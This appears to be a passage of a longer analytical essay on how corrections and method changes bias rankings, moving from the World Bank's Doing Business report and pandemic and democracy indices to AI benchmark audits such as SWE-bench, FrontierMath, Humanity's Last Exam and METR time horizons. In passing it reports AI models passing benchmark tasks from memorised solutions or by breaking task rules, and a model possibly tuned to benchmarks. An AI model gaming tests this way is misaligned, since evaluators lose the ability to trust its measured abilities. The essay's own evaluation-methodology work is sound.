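The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easily a company could register property, pay taxes and deal with other regulations. Governments designed reforms to climb it. Chile moved the other way after the socialist Michelle Bachelet returned to the presidency in 2014, as Scroll.in's *World Bank to review Chile's Ease of Doing Business ranking* records:

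| Edition | Chile's rank |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 34 |
| 2015 | 41 |
| 2016 | 48 |
| 2017 | 57 |
| 2018 | 55 |

World Bank staff had changed the method several times over this period. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that he couldn't defend "the integrity" of the process behind those changes (quoted in the Oakland Institute's *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*). He suggested that politics might have played a part, then retracted this.

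Romer also recalculated Chile's rank using the old method for the whole period. Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the "Doing Business" Ranking FUBAR* (2018) describes his chart, in which Chile falls substantially under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and stays roughly flat under Bachelet, nearly the reverse of what the published rankings showed.

Augusto López-Claros, who had run the rankings, conceded that changes in method explained some of Chile's decline. But he argued in *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) that other countries had reformed more. Over four editions, Chile introduced two reforms, Colombia six and Mexico eight. That difference could lower Chile's rank even under a constant method, but Romer's recalculation showed no large fall under Bachelet.

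Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, of the Center for Global Development, used a fixed method to build their own ranking from the published data. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, they concluded that Chile's socialists had good reason to distrust the Bank, though they thought a conspiracy unlikely. Recalculation can show that a change in the formula altered a country's rank, but not that anyone intended it. The Bank would have faced much less suspicion if it had published a fixed-method ranking alongside its official one each year.

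The World Bank suspended its Doing Business report in August 2020 because of problems with the data. In December, its own review found irregularities in the figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. In September 2021, WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, reported that staff had raised China from 85th to 78th under pressure from the Bank's leadership. According to the firm, staff first tried changing the method, such as by including Hong Kong's results, and only then altered individual inputs. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her.

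Searching for a defensible method that gives the desired rank is much the same as editing the data, and someone who has done the first may find the second a small step.

The Bank ended Doing Business the same month. Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It adds company surveys to expert judgement. It also scores three areas separately, without an overall ranking, so Bank staff no longer have a single national rank to defend.

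### The best-prepared country

The Global Health Security Index measures how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners published the first edition in October 2019, ranking the United States first and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, and both countries reported some of the highest numbers of cases and deaths.

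The surprise here came from an event outside the index that its users cared about, whereas Caltech's critics had only their opinion of the school. Raw death tolls are still a crude standard for preparedness, because large countries have more people to infect and countries that test widely record more of their deaths.

The GHS Index team published a second edition with a revised framework in December 2021. Devex's *World 'dangerously unprepared' for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021) reported that the United States ranked first again, although its score fell. This suggests that the team was not trying to make the rankings match how countries fared in the pandemic. The methodology from NTI (2021) kept a neutral weighting but allowed users to set their own weights. It included two measures specific to COVID-19 as background information for comparison with the final scores.

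The team also rescored the 2019 data under the 2021 framework. The average country scored 40.2 out of 100 in the first edition and 38.9 in 2021, but GHS Index's *Global preparedness* reports a rise of 0.1 from the rescored 2019 average. The apparent decline between the published editions came entirely from the change in framework.

The interpretation of the index changed most. GHS Index (2021) explained that the index identifies capacities and gaps but "cannot predict how leaders will use national assets when a crisis occurs". This is plausible, since a country can own plenty of ventilators and be slow to act. But the same explanation would excuse any failure by any high-scoring country. To stay testable, the index needs at least a claim about averages. Some well-prepared countries and some badly prepared ones will have bad leaders, so across many countries a higher score should still go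 with fewer deaths.

Researchers who tested this got conflicting results. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 Lancet analysis of 177 countries, found no meaningful association between preparedness scores, including this index, and rates of infection or death among the infected. Trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how many more people died than in normal times, adjusting for under-reporting and the age of each population. On this measure, countries with higher scores had lower mortality.

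The corrections in the second study make sense for any index, because COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones and countries with weak health systems missed many deaths. But the researchers chose them when they already knew that the raw figures made this index look bad, and some of the study's authors had worked on the index. The Lancet analysis also adjusted for age, so that correction can't fully explain why the two studies reached different answers. An outside criterion leaves less room for argument, but people can also revise the criterion after seeing the results. A fairer test would fix the measure of deaths now and apply it to the next epidemic.

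### When ratings fall and counts don't

Political scientists disagree about whether to measure democracy by expert judgement, the established method, or by simpler counts. Many believe that democracy has been declining around the world. Much of the evidence comes from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of country experts to rate things like the fairness of elections.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, collected indicators that depend less on expert ratings, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the past decade. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* describes the two explanations they considered. News coverage of threats to democracy may have made experts quicker to lower a country's rating, or would-be autocrats may have learned subtler ways to damage democracy that the indicators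 don't capture.

Members of the V-Dem project and others answered that their tests showed no sign of growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts. They also questioned the contrast between objective and subjective data. Someone counting lost elections has to decide which elections were real contests and whether a handpicked successor counts as a new government, and these judgements are hard to see in a spreadsheet. Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had meant to provoke a debate, not to settle it.

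A count can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a president's friends buy the country's newspapers, and the government then stops jailing journalists because they no longer criticize it. The number of journalists in prison falls while the press becomes less free. An expert who knew the country well would notice, but an expert's lower rating might equally reflect a year of gloomy headlines. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes the choice between expert ratings and counts as one between more risk of bias and more risk of missing what is hard to measure.

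Both explanations predict a gap between the two measures, so the gap can't show which one is right. Changing the counts to match the experts' ratings would assume that the autocrats are subtle, and discarding the ratings would assume that the experts are biased. Researchers need a case where the explanations predict different things. If the experts have become harsher, they should rate the same description of a country lower than they used to. V-Dem already asks its experts to rate invented countries so that it can adjust for strict and lenient raters, and repeating identical descriptions over the years would reveal a drift. If the experts are instead seeing real damage early, the countries they mark down should later show more damage in the counts than countries with the same record whose ratings held steady.

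AI evaluators can run both tests more quickly. Suppose safety researchers rate each new model as more deceptive than the last, while an automated test catches the same number of lies in each. Having the researchers re-mark old and new transcripts together, without names or dates, would show whether the mismatch is only criteria drift. If the old transcripts keep their original marks and the new ones still look worse, the evaluators should search the new ones for kinds of deception that the automated test doesn't count. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should then check what they find.

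## Correcting faulty test items without favouring one answer

Publishers of country and university rankings mostly changed their formulas, whereas AI evaluators more often change single items by correcting an answer key, rewriting a grading program or deleting a question. Evaluators can make a score less accurate even when every fault they remove is real, depending on where they look for faults. This is true even of wrong answer keys, which seem the safest to correct because anyone with the right expertise can confirm the mistake.

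### How removing real faults can bias a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound and 20 have grading programs so faulty that any attempt has a 50% chance of passing. A model passes 56 of the sound tasks (70%) and 10 of the faulty ones, so its published score is 66%. Evaluators then review some of the tasks and delete every faulty one they find.

| Tasks reviewed | Bad tasks deleted | New score |
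|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.0% |
| Only those the model failed | 10 | 73.3% |
| Only those the model passed | 10 | 62.2% |
| All | 20 | 70.0% |

The evaluators never delete a sound task, but they get the right score only if they review every task. The problem is the same as with the one-sided audit in the earlier probability model, with tasks in place of alarms.

Deleting these tasks can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model is equally good and also scored 66%, but chance gave it different results on the bad tasks. On average, it would have passed five of the ten bad tasks that the first model failed. Deleting those ten raises its score only to 67.8%, which leaves two equally good models more than five points apart. A developer that audits its own model's failures can therefore gain a lead even if every correction is right.

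### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Most leading developers quoted their scores on it. Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether flaws in the models or in the tasks caused the remaining failures.

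OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found about 82 of the tasks (59.4%) faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark.

In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In about 26 more, the tests checked for features the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

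These faults could explain much of the slowdown. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that. OpenAI was right to look among the failures for this purpose, since tests that reject correct solutions will mostly show up there.

But the audit can't show whether scores on the benchmark were too low overall, because it left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions, and nobody knows how many. OpenAI's earlier clean-up, in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 to select the benchmark's 500, was also meant mainly to remove faults that could make a model look less capable than it was.

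OpenAI found separate evidence that models had passed some tasks unfairly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was missing from the task description, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorised material. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini needed only the task's identification number. The models had therefore seen at least some of the solutions in training, but the test doesn't show how many of their passes depended on that exposure.

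Deleting the 82 faulty tasks would have made the scores hard to interpret for the same reason. A score of 80.9% would rise to 96.8% if the model had passed none of them, but only to 89.4% if it had passed 31, perhaps from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of publishing corrected scores, and advised other developers to stop reporting it too.

### What a full review finds among the passes

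Researchers in image recognition have relabelled a whole test set, which gives some idea of what the missing half of such an audit might find. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection in which each image has one official label. According to the relabelling, 11.1% of the official labels name something that isn't in the picture.

Guo then looked at the images that classifiers got wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. All 66 classifiers in one group failed on the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those had wrong labels. Items that models fail are therefore a good place to look for errors, but a poor basis for estimating how common errors are across a benchmark. Applying the 59.4% from OpenAI's audit to all 500 tasks would probably greatly overestimate the number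 of faulty ones.

Guo's figures also imply that about one in twenty of the images ResNet-50 got "right" has a wrong label, so the classifier was credited for naming something that wasn't in the image. Only about a fifth of all the wrong labels are on the 1,892 images where no classifier matched the label. Each of the other wrong labels was matched by at least one classifier.

Coding tests have different kinds of faults from image labels, so these proportions don't apply to SWE-bench Verified. But they are a reason not to assume that the items a model passes are sound just because people have noticed faults only in the items it fails.

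### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter checked each task's instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged tasks that looked faulty. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

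| Step | Tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Confirmed by agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Confirmed by engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This audit was less one-sided than the first, because it also covered tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about this fault, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests are probably harder to spot, since nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad solution passes. Reviewers have to think of a wrong solution that would pass.

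The engineers judged 482 tasks sound, but a model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass or misled the model. On those tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution before, or the engineers may have been too quick to call the task broken.

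A model that scores 80.3% on the full benchmark could score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the 482 sound tasks, depending on how many of the 249 broken ones it passed. Whether 80.3% is too high or too low cannot be determined from the published audit.

The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they had no chance to find faults in the other 445. If they knew that a filter had picked out every task they reviewed, they may also have expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have helped with both problems.

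### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. In 2026, Epoch reviewed every problem, so the choice of problems to review could not bias the scores.

Epoch's estimates of the error rate rose steeply. Early on, Epoch AI had mathematicians carry out second reviews of a random sample, and they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it released new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June, with changes to 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the details:

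| Part | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The first estimate was far too low even though it came from a random sample. Random sampling prevents reviewers from looking only where they expect trouble, but it doesn't help them recognise an error. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't redo the work can easily miss a mistake. If the first and last figures count the same kind of error, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight errors.

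Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were higher across the board on version 2 of FrontierMath and that the models ranked in a similar order. An even-handed review should produce this general rise, although it would be suspicious after a one-sided audit. A FrontierMath answer is usually a specific number or formula, so a model is very unlikely to match a wrong official answer by luck. A wrong key therefore denies points to models that solve the problem and gives hardly any to models that don't. Corrections to other kinds of test could move scores either way, because coding tests can be too strict or too lenient, and models can match a wrong multiple-choice key by guessing.

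Epoch doesn't explain in its notices how the AI looked for errors. If the AI compared the official answers with those of leading models, it would have been better at finding errors in problems those models could solve. The human review should have caught false alarms, but not necessarily errors the AI missed.

OpenAI's access to the questions also created a possible conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. The correction provides a weak test of whether this access affected scores, because a model that had memorised a wrong official answer would lose that point once Epoch corrected it. The general rise in scores gives no sign of this, although a few lost points would be hard to see among so many gains. Anthropic's Claude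 Fable 5 led version 2 at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. Its makers accepted questions only if current models failed them. Guo's results suggest that this filter is risky, since every model can fail a question either because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

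In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and 1,143 repaired questions passed a further check. The researchers labelled the remaining 689 uncertain and kept them, with notes on what kind of expert could settle each one.

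These are some of the results, as the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. "Repaired questions" are those where the question or its official answer was changed.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
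| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

The reviewers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but the revision didn't obviously favour Qwen. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, a smaller gain than four of the six other models made. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie.

Oddly, though, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the whole exam. Grok answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly but only 29% of all questions. Some of the uncertain questions probably still have wrong answers, which would lower the overall score. Reviewers may also notice a wrong official answer more easily when AI models keep giving the right one, so the repaired questions could be relatively easy for models.

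More worryingly, some repairs may have moved the official answer towards a mistake that the models share. Reviewers could send a question for another expert check if several strong models all failed it, and the AI that proposed repairs saw earlier models' responses. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but the experts may still have found a confident, unanimous answer persuasive. Experts could check for this by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

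### Choosing items by their statistical pattern

Evaluators can also use a fixed statistical rule to choose which items to review, so that their surprise at a ranking doesn't influence the choice. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything a benchmark reveals about a model's ability, models that do well on one question should tend to do well on every other question. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern and may be faulty.

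One study calculated the average correlation between each question's results and those of every other question. Experts then inspected the 50 questions with the most suspicious averages in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws.

Some of these flaws were in the grading. The software that marked GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accepted "$7" as the price of some popsicles and ice cream but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues also report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before an earlier revision of GSM8K and second after it. Most strong models now answer nearly all of GSM8K's questions correctly, so a few faulty questions can decide how they rank.

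The method also found a safety question that rewarded models for misunderstanding it. It asked, in heavy slang, for a character who was a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", to test whether the model would write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't realise "bird" meant a woman wrote about actual birds and scored higher on safety as a result.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more elaborate version of the formula behind Epoch's index. The chance that a model with ability θ gives the official answer to a question is

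c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As in Epoch's formula, *b* is the difficulty and *a* the slope. This formula adds *c*, the chance that a very weak model matches the official answer, and the ceiling *d*, the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. The curve is fitted to each question twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models match the official answer less often, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

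They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, after weighing the judgements of several other strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. A correctly labelled question that strong models consistently get wrong could therefore be counted as mislabelled.

In the same analysis, a model called Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B gave the official answer on 78% of the questions with apparently wrong labels, while similar models did so on 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Correcting those labels would lower its score. An audit of only the questions it was marked wrong on would have missed about 78% of the labels, because its answers matched them.

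### What the pattern takes for granted

Flagging items whose results don't fit the rest assumes that the rest measure what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose 90 questions test knowledge and ten ask about invented events, where the correct response is to admit not knowing. If stronger models are more willing to guess, they will do worse than weaker models on those ten, and a statistical filter would flag all of them. Deleting them would make the benchmark more consistent, but the benchmark would no longer test honesty.

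The study of upper arms and politics dropped two questions for the same kind of reason. A low correlation can mean that a question is bad or that it measures something different. To tell which, someone has to read the question with the benchmark's stated construct in mind. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions testing different skills can correlate negatively, and they use the statistics only to decide which questions experts should read. Even on their best benchmark, automatic deletion would have removed eight sound questions out of 50.

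The second assumption, which often holds, is that strong models don't make the same mistakes. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and found that the official answer was wrong in all 63 and the models' answer was right in 61.

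But looking for questions where every model disagrees with the official answer doesn't find all the errors. Earlier experts had already corrected 85 answers in the same set of questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original answer in only 34 of those cases, so this method would have missed the other 51. Statistical methods can also miss errors in questions that every model passes, because the results contain no pattern to analyse. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 questions on which all the general-purpose models gave the same answer, usually the official one.

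### Sampling the passes

Evaluators still commonly check only the questions that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, rechecked an official answer only if no more than one model had given it, and found and corrected two errors. The corrections were sound, but this rule could hardly have uncovered an error that had helped most of the models.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a better design. It audited 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and a random 60 that all twelve had answered correctly. The auditor received the questions in mixed order, without knowing their group or any model's answer, and worked out its own answer before judging the official one. The auditor flagged 125 of the 612 questions. Removing those raised every model's accuracy by two to three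 points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied.

The auditor in this study was also an AI, Claude Opus 5.5, so it could make the same mistakes as the other models even with their answers hidden. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models agreed on an alternative answer. The auditor's flag remained on 59 of these, and in 45 of the 59 its answer matched theirs. Either the official answers were wrong or the AIs shared an error, and the researchers have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can judge which.

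Reviewing a random sample of passes takes much less work than reviewing all of them. Suppose OpenAI had also checked 60 of the 362 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 solved reliably, and found three with tests that accept wrong solutions. That would suggest about 18 such tasks among the 362, compared with the 82 faulty ones among the failures. If the reviewers had found none, there could still be around 17, because when 5% of tasks are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a one in twenty chance of containing none of them.

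## Re-estimating how long a task AI can complete

Evaluators can change the scores on some measures by changing only the statistics, not the items or the marks. One such measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced in March 2025. It expresses AI ability as the time people need to do the same work, a unit anyone can understand. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of the results helped build support for slowing AI development. METR has since changed the tasks twice and corrected the statistics once.

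### From human hours to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. METR times professionals with about five years' experience as they attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

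An AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes two checks on these attempts. Software and human reviewers look for passes that the model got by breaking the task's rules. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough allowance of text to work with, since too small an allowance can cause undeserved failures.

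METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people *t* hours, the model's chance of completing it is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

The fit estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

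Here are two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Time a person needs | Chance of success if β = 1 | Chance of success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The first model has an 80% horizon of one hour and the second only 15 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon has an even chance of success on average across four-hour tasks, but its chance on each task varies. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

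Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) acknowledged that getting better at long tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes make the curve flatter.

### A larger set of tasks

The horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But only 14 of the original suite's 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, so estimates for the newest models were very uncertain. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 to measure these models better. It added 73 tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks, removed 15 and altered 53, which left 102 unchanged. METR removed or altered tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily pass them without doing the work. Version 1.1 also ran on different testing software.

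METR published the old and new estimates together:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it admitted that it had chosen them without "rigid selection criteria". Nothing suggests that anyone picked tasks to make progress look faster, but a written rule for choosing tasks would have let outsiders check.

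METR also reported that most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. That is only mildly reassuring, because the old interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The two suites also shared many tasks, while the intervals describe how much an estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks.

A better check separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on both suites with both systems:

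| Testing software | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| New | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon with both the old and the new software. The new software lowered the horizon on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones, so the rise in o3's published estimate came from the new tasks.

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks in the suite. Revising these times can change a model's time horizon even if the model passes the same tasks, so whoever revises them should not know which models passed which tasks.

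### A mistake in the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, using a technique called regularisation that is meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty was too strong and made every curve too shallow. Effectively removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The correction tended to raise the 50% horizons of weak models, and it generally raised 80% horizons for all models.

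The correction came less than two weeks after METR published a surprisingly high estimate for Opus 4.6. METR explains the mistake but doesn't say what led staff to find it. Even if the high estimate prompted the search, the change fixed an error. Anyone can see the penalty in the published code and judge whether it belongs there without knowing which models gain. METR also removed it for every model, including those whose horizons then rose.

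But researchers who start looking for errors because a result surprised them may stop too early, as physicists did when they looked for errors only until their results agreed with Millikan's. METR reduced this risk by then examining other choices in the analysis, most of which it had no reason to consider mistakes.

### Twelve hours or seven

METR's comparison, published the same month, was in effect a multiverse analysis. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon and was therefore the most sensitive to the choice of method:

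| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As published after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Other curve shapes | About 8 to 12 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

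All but the last of these are well within the 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote of the 12-hour estimate, "I don't take the specific number literally", even though she works at METR.

The drop to about seven hours on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. A developer could have trained a model on the 34 of 228 tasks that METR has published, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar work elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

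The comparison of curve shapes also showed that a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force the fit towards a shallow curve. A shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and the suite has too few very long tasks to constrain it. This flaw is obvious without expert intuition, as is R-Judge's high score for a program that always answers "unsafe".

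METR also compared the curves using cross-validation, which didn't depend on where anyone thought Opus 4.6 should rank. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A version of the formula with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Based on METR's figures, that version would have put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR's public chart kept the original formula, which gave a higher estimate.

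The adjustment for errors in task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and that experts' guesses are slightly less accurate. These errors matter most for the longest tasks. If several tasks take eight hours and timing errors put one of them at 16, a model that passes it gets credit for 16-hour work. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. It stresses that this estimate could be far off, because a similar amount of added error sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

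### Steady doubling times and uncertain levels

Most of METR's alternatives lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, but other reasonable corrections would raise it. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's adjustment for errors in task lengths lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. An evaluator could have a good reason to make either correction alone, and could use it to move the result substantially in the direction they prefer.

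Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. It only shifts the dates. If all horizons are ten times too long, models will reach any given horizon about 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests. At seven months per doubling, that is about two years, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out.

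Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones reduce a model's reliability more than the easy ones improve it. In METR's March comparison, however, most alternative methods made the 80% horizon longer. Moss also thought that even a tenfold error would change forecasts by at most about a year.

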